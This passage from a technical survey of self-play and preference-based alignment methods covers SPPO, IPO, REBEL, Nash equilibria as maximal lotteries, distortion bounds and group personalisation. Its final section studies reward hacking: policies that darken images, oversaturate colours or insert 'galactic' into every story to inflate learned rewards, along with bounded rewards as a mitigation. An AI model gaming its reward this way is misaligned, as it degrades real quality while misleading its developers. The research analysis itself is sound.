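The trainer can estimate the win rate by comparing y with a few other samples. Z is harder, because it is the sum of π_t(y)e^(η P(y ≻ π_t)) over every possible answer. Estimating it would take extra samples and more calls to the judge, so Wu and colleagues replace log Z with η/2. The loss becomes

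[log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η(P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)]²,

averaged over answers from π_t. An answer that wins half its comparisons should keep its probability, and better answers should gain.

The value η/2 is the limit of log Z in one extreme case, where a coin flip decides the preference between every two answers and all win rates approach 1/2 as the number of answers grows. At the other extreme, the answers have a strict ranking and their win rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, so log Z approaches log((e^η − 1)/η). This is 0.54 for η = 1 but about 993 for η = 1,000, the η used in the experiments. Wu and colleagues chose η/2 partly to allow for irrational and intransitive preferences.

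At η = 1,000, the choice can reverse the direction of the update. An answer with a win rate of 0.8 gets a target of 1,000 × (0.8 − 0.5) = +300, but under a strict ranking the exact target would be 800 − 993 = −193, because such a large step moves nearly all the probability from the other answers to the top 1%.

The constant 1/2 is easier to justify as the usual self-play baseline, because a policy's average win rate against itself is 1/2. Tang and colleagues keep it in RSPO because estimating the average from a small batch would add noise.

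### What a target of 300 means

To meet a target of 300 natural-log units, an answer must become e³⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, times as likely. This is usually impossible. If a policy gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 1/2, the whole answer has a log-probability of about −139, which can rise by only 139 even if the policy learns to write that answer every time. A losing answer can still meet a target of −300, because log-probability has no lower limit.

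The target therefore sets the direction of the update. At the start of a round the log-ratio is zero, and the gradient of the loss is an ordinary policy gradient with a weight proportional to η(P − 1/2). Once the answer has become 20 times as likely, its log-ratio is 3 and the weight has dropped by only 1%. The squared loss would restrain the policy if η were small, but at 1,000 it pushes the policy with almost constant force. In practice, the tiny learning rate (at most 5 × 10⁻⁷) and the length of each round (one pass over about 20,000 prompts) limit the change.

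This also means that the convergence theorem doesn't explain how well the practical algorithm performs. Wu and colleagues prove that the average policy approaches the equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T over T rounds, provided that η shrinks at the same rate and each regression is solved exactly. With η fixed at 1,000, the inequality in their proof can't guarantee the average policy a win rate above 0.05% against its worst opponent, however many rounds it trains. The policy can do far better than this because the real updates are much smaller than the formula prescribes.

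### Three losses on one pair

To put DPO, IPO and SPPO on the same scale, let a be the winner's log-ratio multiplied by τ and b the loser's, with τ = 1/η for SPPO. When the judge is certain about the pair, the losses are

- DPO: −log σ(a − b)
- IPO: (a − b − 1/2)²
- SPPO: (a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)².

The best gap is 1/2 for IPO and 1 for SPPO. They differ because IPO's win rates include each answer's ties with itself, which makes them 3/4 and 1/4, while this form of SPPO uses win rates of 1 and 0.

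| State of the policy | a | b | DPO loss | IPO loss | SPPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Winner up, loser down | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Both down, loser further | −1 | −1.5 | 0.47 | 0 | 3.25 |
| Very wide gap | 2 | −2 | 0.02 | 12.25 | 4.50 |

DPO gives the very wide gap the lowest loss, and would give an even wider gap a lower one. IPO penalises that state most heavily, but it gives the lowest possible loss to a policy that has made both answers rarer. Only SPPO distinguishes the two middle states. Wu and colleagues consider this distinction important when each prompt has just one pair, and cite evidence that DPO lowers the loser's probability while hardly changing the winner's.

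SPPO's advantage over DPO and IPO depends on the constant it uses for log Z. An error in that constant shifts the targets for a and b by the same amount, which leaves the gap between them unchanged. The loss can therefore set the wrong absolute values for the two targets, which DPO and IPO leave undetermined.

### The 2024 experiments

Wu and colleagues started from two small open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They split about 60,000 prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection into three parts and used one part per round. In each round, the current policy wrote five answers to every prompt, and PairRM, the 0.4-billion-parameter comparison model, compared them with each other. An answer's estimated win rate was its average over all five, including a tie with itself, so an answer that won outright against the other four had a win rate of 0.9 and a target of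 400.

The team then trained only on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers, to match earlier work with DPO, whereas the theory averages over all the answers the policy generates. The results below are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent.

| Starting model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SPPO | 17.1 | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 |
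| Mistral-7B, repeated DPO | 17.1 | 23.8 | 24.2 | 22.3 |
| Mistral-7B, repeated IPO | 17.1 | 23.8 | 21.1 | 20.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, SPPO | 22.9 | 31.7 | 35.2 | 38.8 |

After one round, the three methods were within about a point of each other. SPPO then kept improving while DPO and IPO fell back, and IPO's answers grew much longer. SPPO's final lead over DPO depends on which DPO model it is compared with. Wu and colleagues' DPO run finished 6.2 points behind SPPO, but a model released by the company Snorkel, also trained from the same Mistral model with three rounds of DPO, scored 26.4%, only 2.1 points behind. SPPO also beat the Snorkel model on Arena-Hard, by 23.3 to 20.7. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10, SPPO dropped from 7.51 to 7.21 before ending at 7.59, about level with Snorkel's 7.58.

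An ablation estimated each win rate from two answers instead of five. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate was 28.3%, almost the same as with five, while the raw win rate fell from 31.0% to 28.2% and the answers were about 9% shorter. Training evidently doesn't require precise win rates. This makes sense if the targets matter mainly for whether they raise or lower an answer's probability, since the best answer still gets a positive target and the worst a negative one. The team still generated five answers per prompt and used PairRM to find the best and worst, so the result doesn't show that two samples per prompt are enough.

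On six academic tests, the Mistral model's average rose from 65.7 to 66.8 in the first two rounds, then fell to 66.4. Most of that drop came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the score fell from 44.4 to 42.7. Wu and colleagues mention the "alignment tax", the idea that training on preferences can make a model lose some general ability. The repeated DPO and IPO runs lost more and ended about a point below the starting model. With Llama-3-8B, SPPO raised the average in every round, from 68.4 to 70.3. More than half of that gain came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The Llama model's maths score also fell slightly.

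### Cancelling the constant

Two methods from the same months avoid approximating Z. Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it disappears when the trainer subtracts the equation for one answer from the equation for another:

log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_t(y′)) = η[P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t)].

*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) fits the left side to the right with a cross-entropy loss and has finite-sample guarantees. But according to Wu and colleagues, the practical version uses the ordinary DPO loss in repeated rounds. That loss uses only which answer won, so it trains the policy the same way whether the winner leads by 0.1 or 0.8 in win rate, and the gap again has no limit. The experiments also used GPT-4 to score each answer and added GPT-4's own answers to the training data. The results therefore reflect help from a stronger model as well as the method, and are weak evidence about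 the loss in the theorem.

*REBEL* uses a squared loss and allows any reward r:

[(1/η)(log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_t(y′))) − (r(y) − r(y′))]².

If r is the win rate against the current policy, an exact solution reproduces the self-play update without approximating log Z. The method stores no critic, so it needs less memory than PPO. Its main theorem also tolerates imperfect regression. After T rounds, at least one of the policies falls short of any chosen rival by no more than a multiple of

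√(1/T) + √(C · ε),

where ε is the average squared error of the regression and C is the largest ratio between an answer's probability under the rival and under the policy that supplies the comparison answers. The coverage term C is the weak point for language models. If the rival writes some excellent answer 1,000 times as often, an error of only 0.001 makes the second term 1, as large as the whole range of a win rate.

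The main language experiments used scalar reward models, so they test the regression but not the preference probability. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, GPT-4 preferred REBEL's output to human-written summaries 70.2% of the time, compared with 67.4% for PPO and 63.1% for repeated DPO. REBEL and DPO were also used to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same pairs, each containing the best and worst of five answers. REBEL reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 44.9% for DPO, which suggests that the size of the reward difference carries useful information. Two more rounds of REBEL changed the AlpacaEval win rate little (50.0%, then 49.7%) and lowered the Arena-Hard score from 34.5 to 30.0, perhaps because the policy overfitted to the prompts.

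SPPO reached 38.8% from the same Llama model, also with UltraFeedback prompts. REBEL used an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model, about 20 times the size of PairRM, so the comparison doesn't establish which loss is better. But it shows that training on an unbounded score from a strong judge can produce a better policy than training on a win rate from a weak judge.

### Online IPO and self-play

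IPO was designed for stored answers, but it becomes a self-play method if the answers come from the current policy. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, sample two answers from the policy at each step, have a preference model judge them, and apply the IPO loss without differentiating through the sampling. Replacing ν with π in the IPO solution gives exactly the condition for the Nash equilibrium of the KL-penalised game. They also prove that the average gradient points in the same direction as self-play with a policy gradient. Unlike a policy-gradient update, each IPO update changes the probability of both answers, which can make the gradient less noisy.

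IPO's bounded objective doesn't by itself stop weak stored answers from affecting which strong answer the policy favors. In the earlier example, people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 90%. Suppose the starting model gives each answer a third of the probability and τ is 0.1. IPO on equally sampled stored answers ends with about 40% on A, 56% on B and 4% on C, because B has the best average win rate. With online IPO, C becomes rare in the data as the policy improves, so B loses the advantage it had from beating C. The policy settles at about 63% on A, 30% on B and 7% on C.

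*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) builds on this property to study what happens when a deployed policy supplies the data for its successor. IPO's formula separates the policy that writes the training answers from the starting model in the penalty, so the paper can analyse the effect of each on its own.

Online DPO doesn't share the link to self-play. With two possible answers, its optimal gap is log(p/(1 − p))/τ and the equilibrium gap is (p − 1/2)/τ, so the two match only when p is 1/2. Still, Calandriello and colleagues found little difference between the two losses in practice when the penalty was weak. Both losses start with a gradient proportional to P − 1/2 and diverge only as the gap approaches its target, which is far from the starting gap when the penalty is weak.

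The experiment trained a 770-million-parameter policy to summarise news articles, with three runs per method and PaLM 2 as the judge. Online IPO beat online DPO 60.8% of the time and Nash-MD-PG 62.1%. It roughly tied with IPO-MD, a variant that samples from Nash-MD's mixture. Its largest win was 79.1% against ordinary reinforcement learning on a scalar reward, but that figure overstates its advantage because the team had chosen the checkpoints of the other methods, including online IPO, by how well they beat the reinforcement learning policy.

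Calandriello and colleagues conclude that online IPO and IPO-MD are closer to a Nash equilibrium than the other methods. Their wins over Nash-MD-PG are weak evidence for this, because IPO-MD beat Nash-MD-PG 60.8% of the time even though the two methods should, in theory, converge to the same solution at the same settings. Gradient noise is a more likely explanation for Nash-MD-PG's losses. Online IPO's lead over DPO hasn't held up everywhere either, since online DPO narrowly beat online IPO in the Nash Prox experiments.

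### Changes to SPPO's targets

SPPO measures each change from the latest policy π_t, and its loss does not include the starting model, so moderate changes can add up over several rounds. A target between −η/2 and η/2 limits the change in each round but not the total change. This is probably why the penalty that RSPO adds to the same regression helped.

*S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the win rates themselves, moving the target towards a tie when two answers mean nearly the same thing, because PairRM often gives one of them a high win rate. Without this change, at η = 1,000, a spurious win rate of 0.8 produces the same target of 300 as a genuine one.

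## Deciding whether the equilibrium is the right target

If the preference model is accurate and training reaches the equilibrium, then, ignoring the KL penalty, no other policy beats the trained policy more than half the time. Whether this is good for the model's users depends on how the trained policy responds when they disagree about which answer is better.

### Three types of people

Munos and colleagues imagine a population of three types. Each type has a firm view about one pair of answers and picks at random on the other two pairs. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and the other two types make up 1/3 + ε/2 each. The table uses ε = 0.06.

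| Type | Share | Always prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.3% | y₂ to y₁ |
| 2 | 36.3% | y₁ to y₃ |
| 3 | 36.3% | y₃ to y₂ |

Everyone in type 1 and half of everyone else picks y₂ over y₁, so y₂ wins that comparison with probability 0.273 + 0.727/2 ≈ 0.637. By the same calculation, y₁ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₂, each with probability 0.682, which completes a cycle.

Under equal sampling, the average win rates are 0.515 for y₁, 0.485 for y₂ and 0.500 for y₃. A Bradley–Terry model therefore scores y₁ highest, and a policy that maximises the score with no KL penalty always answers y₁. The equilibrium gives the three answers probabilities of about 0.363, 0.363 and 0.273. Against that mixture, y₁ wins

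0.363 × 0.5 + 0.363 × 0.363 + 0.273 × 0.682 ≈ 0.5,

and the same holds for the other two.

The equilibrium also changes smoothly with the population. If ε moves from 0.001 to −0.001, the score-maximising policy switches from always answering y₁ to always answering y₂, while each equilibrium probability changes by at most 0.002. But much of this contrast comes from leaving out the KL penalty. With τ = 0.1 and a starting model that gives each answer probability 1/3, maximising the score at ε = 0.06 gives the three answers probabilities of about 54%, 16% and 30%, which also change smoothly with ε.

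Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium fits the diversity of the population better than a single answer does. That is fair when the types are nearly equal in size, but the mixture doesn't weight answers by the size of the groups that favour them. Type 1 is the smallest group and its one firm view favours y₂, yet y₃ is the answer with the reduced probability. In a cycle of three, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Only type 1 has a view on y₁ against y₂, so when type 1 shrinks, that margin shrinks and so does y₃'s probability.

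### Maximal lotteries

Voting theorists have known this kind of mixture since the 1960s as a maximal lottery, and researchers who study dueling bandits call it the von Neumann winner. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove that the equilibrium without a KL penalty is a maximal lottery. The proof allows for people who are indifferent between two answers but assumes that they then choose at random, so it would not hold if they tended to pick an answer because of its position.

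The main example has five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue is the Condorcet winner because it beats both red and green 3–2, so the maximal lottery always picks it. If all pairs are sampled equally often, Bradley–Terry scores rank the colours by total pairwise wins (the Borda count). Red has 7, blue 6 and green 2, so a score-maximising policy answers red. Without green, blue would have 3 wins and red 2, and the same policy would answer blue.

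Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced this with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 2,048 synthetic comparisons. PPO on a learned score put nearly all the probability on red, and switched to blue when they removed green. SPO, the self-play algorithm, produced blue both times. When three equal groups had cyclic preferences, SPO produced each colour about a third of the time, whereas PPO converged on one arbitrary colour. The experiment confirms that the two algorithms behave like the two voting rules, but it used only one prompt and three one-word answers, so it provides little evidence about how often the rules disagree on real prompts.

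A rule is Condorcet consistent if it always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one. The Smith set, which extends the idea to cases without a winner, is the smallest group of answers in which every member beats every answer outside the group. If A, B and C form a cycle and each of them beats D, the Smith set is {A, B, C}. A rule is Smith consistent if it only gives answers from the Smith set, and the equilibrium is Smith consistent when no two answers tie.

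An answer in the set can still have zero probability in the equilibrium. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* gives an example with four answers, in which two-thirds of people prefer the winner of each pair. y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₄, y₃ beats y₁ and y₄, and y₄ beats y₁. The only equilibrium gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ a probability of one-third each and y₄ a probability of zero, although two-thirds of people prefer y₄ to y₁.

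### A majority favourite takes everything

If 51% of people prefer y₁ and 49% prefer y₂, the equilibrium policy outputs y₁ every time, and so does score maximisation, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out. A change of two percentage points in the population would move all the probability to y₂, so when there is a majority favourite, the equilibrium no longer changes smoothly as it did in the three-type example. It can give probability to an answer that only a minority prefers only when there is no majority favourite.

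The case for optimism is that majority favourites, or Condorcet winners, may be rare. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility* assumes that each labeller ranks all n answers without ties, that the KL penalty is vanishingly small, and that the rankings come from the Luce model. This model gives every answer a positive weight and fills each ranking from the top, choosing each next answer with probability proportional to its weight. If the weights stay within fixed limits, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as 1/√n for three labellers and approaches 1/n for large panels. When n is large, the equilibrium is therefore almost certain to mix several answers.

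This result depends on holding the panel fixed while the number of answers grows. Under the Luce model, a random labeller ranks answer i above answer j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where the λ's are the weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the weights differ, the whole population therefore has no cycles, and its favourite is the answer with the largest weight. In the theorem, that answer stops being the favourite because a small panel judging thousands of answers will, by chance, prefer some other answer to it. A preference model that estimated the population's probabilities correctly would again favour a single answer. The diversity in this result comes from sampling noise, which is a poor way to represent minorities.

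With few answers, a majority favourite is common even without this problem. In the same paper, a simulation with three answers and random shares for the six possible rankings produced a cycle in about 6% of cases, so one answer must have been the majority favourite in the other 94%.

### Changing the payoff

A developer might hope to soften this by replacing the probability with some function of it, Ψ(P), as the payoff in the game. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, work out which functions keep the voting properties, assuming no ties and no KL penalty:

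- The game is Condorcet consistent exactly when Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above 1/2 and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below it.
- For a Ψ that is continuous at 1/2, Smith consistency also requires Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2).

Both the probability and its log-odds satisfy these conditions, so bounding the reward doesn't affect which answer wins when there is a favourite, or which answers are in the Smith set. It only affects the mixture inside a cycle. In the earlier cycle, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%. The third row below uses a payoff of 1 for any majority and 0 for any minority, which jumps at 1/2 but is also Smith consistent.

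| Payoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Log-odds | 13% | 13% | 73% |
| Majority or minority only | 33% | 33% | 33% |

A badly calibrated preference model still leads to the right favourite if it puts every majority on the correct side of 1/2 and gives identical answers exactly 1/2. Smith consistency also requires the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A to add up to 1. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use don't guarantee this. Averaging over both orders, as ByteDance does, ensures it. Close votes remain fragile, since a two-point error on a 51–49 split is enough to reverse the outcome completely.

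### Matching the split instead

If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, a policy could give it 51% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, this target is π(y) ∝ e^(r(y)), the preference-matching policy. Standard RLHF needs only a small change to reach it. Maximising the average of

r(y) − log π(y)

has exactly this solution, because the second term rewards the policy for spreading its probability. It is equivalent to a KL penalty with τ = 1 and a starting model that treats all answers alike.

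Changing the payoff can't make the game do the same. Shi and colleagues consider payoffs that are constant when an answer is compared with itself and otherwise depend smoothly on the ratio of the two answers' target probabilities, which is all that can be learned from a comparison under Bradley–Terry. They prove that no such payoff makes the target the unique equilibrium for every possible target. A payoff that also depends on the number of possible answers can have the target as an equilibrium, but nobody knows that number for a language model.

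The theorem covers the game without a KL penalty. With a penalty of weight τ, two answers, and a starting model that gives them equal probability, the equilibrium log-odds of an answer preferred with probability P are (P − 1/2)/τ. At τ = 0.25, an answer with a 51% preference gets 51% of the probability and one with a 90% preference gets 83%, which is close to the preference rates. But this penalty is about 30 times as heavy as the 0.008 that Munos and colleagues used, and at 0.008 the 51% answer gets 78%. Real starting models also favor some answers over others, and a heavy penalty preserves this bias along with people's disagreements.

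Preference matching also has a flaw that matters for text, because it gives more weight to views that people can phrase in more ways. Suppose the 51% answer has a paraphrase that people like equally well. The policy now chooses among three answers with weights of 51, 51 and 49, so the majority's view gets 68% of the probability. Poor answers could likewise crowd out good ones because there are so many of them. A maximal lottery avoids this, because copies of an answer only split that answer's share.

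### How strongly people care

A vote counts the same however strongly the voter feels. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average utility can be lost as a result. They assume that each person has a utility u(y) between 0 and 1 for every answer y, and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y′))). Each person therefore follows Bradley–Terry, but utilities can differ between people in any way. The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any policy could achieve to the average utility that the method achieves.

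For example, suppose β is 5 and 19.9% of the population values answer a at 1 and answer b at 0, while the rest value b at 0.1 and a at 0. The first group nearly always picks a, while the second picks b only 62% of the time, so each answer wins half its comparisons. Yet a has an average utility of 0.20 and b only 0.08. If the first group shrinks to 19%, b wins 50.5% of comparisons and the equilibrium policy always answers b, although a is still worth more than twice as much on average.

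Gölz and colleagues use examples of this kind to prove that with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

when the number of answers is large. They also prove that the equilibrium achieves this limit. The argument is short. For any two policies with average utilities U and U′,

P(π ≻ π′) − 1/2 ≤ β(L · U − ℓ · U′),

where L = 1/4 is the slope of σ at zero and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β is its average slope between 0 and β. If π is the equilibrium and π′ the policy with the highest average utility, the left side can't be negative, because the equilibrium wins at least half the time. So U′/U is at most L/ℓ, which is the formula above.

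| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of the equilibrium | Upper bound for score maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as people become more reliable, because their mistakes help reveal how strong their preferences are. People make more mistakes when they care less about the difference between two answers. Someone who never makes a mistake reveals only how they rank the answers, not how strongly they prefer one to another.

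The last column applies when there is no limit on drift from the starting model. For large β, the true worst case for score maximisation is at least about β, twice that of the equilibrium. With a KL limit, the worst case for score maximisation can grow exponentially in β, while the equilibrium keeps its bound relative to the best policy within the same limit. In the example behind the exponential result, most training comparisons involve a popular answer that the KL limit keeps the policy from choosing. The fitted scores of the other two answers reflect how each does against the popular one, and the policy chooses the wrong one of the two. The example requires training pairs very different from the starting model's own answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad score maximisation can get when the pairs come from the starting model, as they often do.

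These are worst cases, so they don't show that the equilibrium gives higher average utility on ordinary data. But they do answer part of the objection, because ignoring the strength of preferences is a limit of the data, and the equilibrium has the best possible guarantee among methods that get one comparison per person. Collecting several comparisons from each person, and recording who made them, could in principle do better, because a pattern across one person's choices can show a strong interest that isn't visible in pooled percentages.

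### Different answers for different people

A mixture is fair before an answer is drawn, but each user gets only one answer. When three equal groups have cyclic rankings, everyone gets their favourite a third of the time and their least favourite a third of the time. Someone who asks twice may get contradictory advice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats the spread of answers as a record of unresolved disagreement. That record is useful to a developer who studies the distribution, but a user can't see it from one sample.

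Randomising doesn't raise average satisfaction either. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes two equally common types of user, one with utilities of 1 and 0 for two answers and the other with 0 and 1. Always giving the same answer yields an average utility of 1/2, and so does every fixed mixture of the two. A policy that gives each type its preferred answer reaches 1. The preference model can't be used to tell whether this improvement is possible, because its output is 1/2 both when users are split into these two opposed groups and when they are all indifferent.

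One alternative is to show several answers and let the user, or a model of the user, choose. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, prove that a policy can offer k independent samples and win at least k/(k + 1) of comparisons against any single answer, and that no method can guarantee more. The equilibrium of the usual two-player game is optimal for k = 1 but can fail to benefit from extra samples. In the 51–49 case, it writes the majority's answer k times and still wins only 51% of the time against the other answer. By contrast, two samples from a policy that gives each answer half the time include a given user's favourite 75% of the time. Cai and Zheng reach the optimal rate with a game of k + 1 players, in which each player's answer competes against all the others' answers together.

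Other methods use information about who disagrees. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) lists alternatives for mixed populations, from MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the group that fares worst, to personalised models. Brodkey and colleagues combine personalisation with the equilibrium in an algorithm called GLHF. It takes a list of groups a developer can recognise from, say, account settings. The groups may overlap, so training a separate policy for every combination of K groups could split the data into 2^K small sets. GLHF instead keeps one mixture of answers per group, combines the mixtures for the groups a user belongs to, and updates them from that user's single comparison. In every listed group, no fixed mixture of answers then beats the policy by more than a small margin, which shrinks as the group contributes more comparisons.

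Each group gets the same distortion bound that the equilibrium guarantees for the whole population. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, and the KL limit lets the policy give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under the ordinary equilibrium. Choosing among four coffees is much easier than writing an answer, though. The guarantee covers only the groups the developer lists. A minority that the developer didn't think of, or can't recognise from the account, is still subject to the majorities in whatever groups its members fall into.

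## Testing whether the policy exploits the reward

A policy can hack a learned win rate just as it can hack a learned score. A reward between 0 and 1 might make hacking slower or less harmful than an unbounded score does.

### The case for a bound

Suppose a reward model overrates one strange answer by 20 points. That answer can dominate the update for a whole batch if the reward is the raw score and the trainer doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With a preference probability as the reward and a baseline of 1/2, the answer's weight can't exceed 1/2, the same as for any other certain win. The probability also levels off near 1, so the policy gains little by extending a lead that is already large.

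Fu and colleagues also argue that extreme rewards make it harder for PPO's critic to predict the total reward, and that its errors spread to the advantages. They prove that if the reward at every step is between −1 and 1, the variance of the total is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the factor that discounts later steps. This bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1, a common setting in RLHF. But the variance is still bounded if the only reward comes at the end and lies between 0 and 1, because it then can't exceed 1/4.

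They also prove that the sigmoid gives the least noisy policy gradient among all rewards whose average equals the preference probability. This is a good reason to use the probability instead of a sampled win or loss. The theorem doesn't show that the probability is better than the raw score, because the raw score's average is not the preference probability.

### Why the bound depends on the KL penalty

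Bounding the reward limits how large its errors can be, but the reward can still favor the worse answer. A pairwise judge can prefer even an answer with no real content, which then earns nearly the full reward.

How far the error moves the policy depends on β, the weight of the KL penalty. The optimal policy against a fixed opponent can change the odds between two answers by at most a factor of e^(1/β), which is the limit for the Nash-MD equilibrium with β in place of τ. ByteDance's Pairwise-RL uses β = 0.001, which makes the limit a number with 435 digits.

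For example, suppose the starting model pads one answer in a million, and all its other answers tie with the opponent. The table shows how often the optimal policy pads if the reward model scores padded answers slightly or much higher than the others. Near a tie, the sigmoid rises by only a quarter of a point per point of score, so the raw score gets a penalty four times as heavy to give small leads a similar effect under both rewards.

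| Padded answer's estimated chance of winning | Probability, β = 0.1 | Raw score, β = 0.4 | Probability, β = 0.001 | Raw score, β = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 99.97% (a lead of 8) | 0.015% | 99.8% | about 100% | about 100% |

With the heavier penalty, the bound makes an enormous difference, but only to the large error. With the lighter penalty, the policy pads nearly every answer under both rewards, even if the reward model favours padding only 52% of the time. A bounded reward can then help only by slowing the policy enough that training ends before it gets near the optimum. ByteDance reports steadier training in Pairwise-RL and *Seed1.5-Thinking*, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it.

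### A bounded score from an ordinary reward model

Fu and colleagues call their sigmoid reward preference as reward (PAR). Comparing PAR with the unbounded reward tests the effect of the bound, because both use the same scalar reward model. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with PPO for one pass over the data. The table gives length-controlled win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

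| Reward | End of training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

(They chose the best checkpoint on other prompts, so it can score lower than the last one.)

Training on the raw score destroyed the policy, and PAR prevented this. The clipped reward failed completely, even though it is also bounded at any given moment. Its limits move with the running average, so a policy that keeps raising its scores also keeps raising the upper limit. A bound apparently has to stay fixed, or nearly fixed, to help.

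The best checkpoints are about equally good under all four rewards, so PAR didn't lead to a better policy, but it gave the developer much more time to stop training before the policy got worse. Fu and colleagues say the same, and they expect hacking in any sufficiently long run. In their experiments, several of the unbounded or loosely bounded rewards led to hacking once the reward model's score passed about 6, which PAR's policy never reached.

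They also compared the reward model's preference probabilities with DeepSeek-V3's verdicts. The two agreed fairly well up to a probability of about 0.8, above which the actual win rate fell. At that point the sigmoid's slope is still 0.16, almost two-thirds of its maximum of 0.25. So PAR continues to reward gains where the reward model has become unreliable, though less strongly than the raw score does.

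When Fu and colleagues replaced PPO with GRPO, neither reward led to hacking, and PAR was only slightly better late in training. They think the unbounded reward caused problems mainly through PPO's critic, which GRPO doesn't have.

### Dark images and tiny score gaps

The best-known argument for win rates under GRPO comes from image generation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image model FLUX.1-dev with groups of eight images per prompt. When they used the reward model UnifiedReward, its scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. With another reward model, HPSv2, the colours became oversaturated and quality collapsed at around step 160.

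Pref-GRPO attributes reward hacking to an "illusory advantage." A reward model gives similar images nearly identical scores, and GRPO divides by the tiny standard deviation of the group's scores, which turns trivial gaps into large advantages. Pref-GRPO instead rewards each image's win rate within the group. Win rates spread out between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is larger.

The arithmetic of group normalisation doesn't support this explanation. Wang and colleagues point out that the gradient contains the factor 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. But the gaps between the rewards are proportional to σ, so the factor cancels. In the earlier GRPO example, evenly spaced scores and counted wins gave identical advantages, so converting tiny score gaps into win rates leaves the advantages just as inflated.

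Reward hacking can also occur without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on scalar Bradley–Terry scores, subtracting only the group mean. In creative writing, the reward kept rising while the score on an outside benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

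As a control, Wang and colleagues converted UnifiedReward's scores to win rates within each group and trained on those. The images darkened much less than with the raw scores. Since the ranking of the images was unchanged, only the spacing of the rewards can explain the difference. A few very dark images may have received outlying scores. An outlier in a group of eight can have an advantage of up to 2.65, but using win rates limits the top image's advantage to 1.53 if the images form a strict ranking. If so, large gaps between scores caused the problem, not small ones.

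| Reward | UniGenBench (following the prompt) | GenEval (composition) | ImageReward (quality) | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.3 | 62.9 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Same scores as win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from a pairwise model | 69.5 | 70.5 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

The conversion accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points between the first and last trained policies on UniGenBench. The other 5.1 points came with the pairwise model, which generates reasoning before its verdict and may simply judge images more accurately. The evidence that the images darkened less is a set of sample images, not a measurement of brightness.

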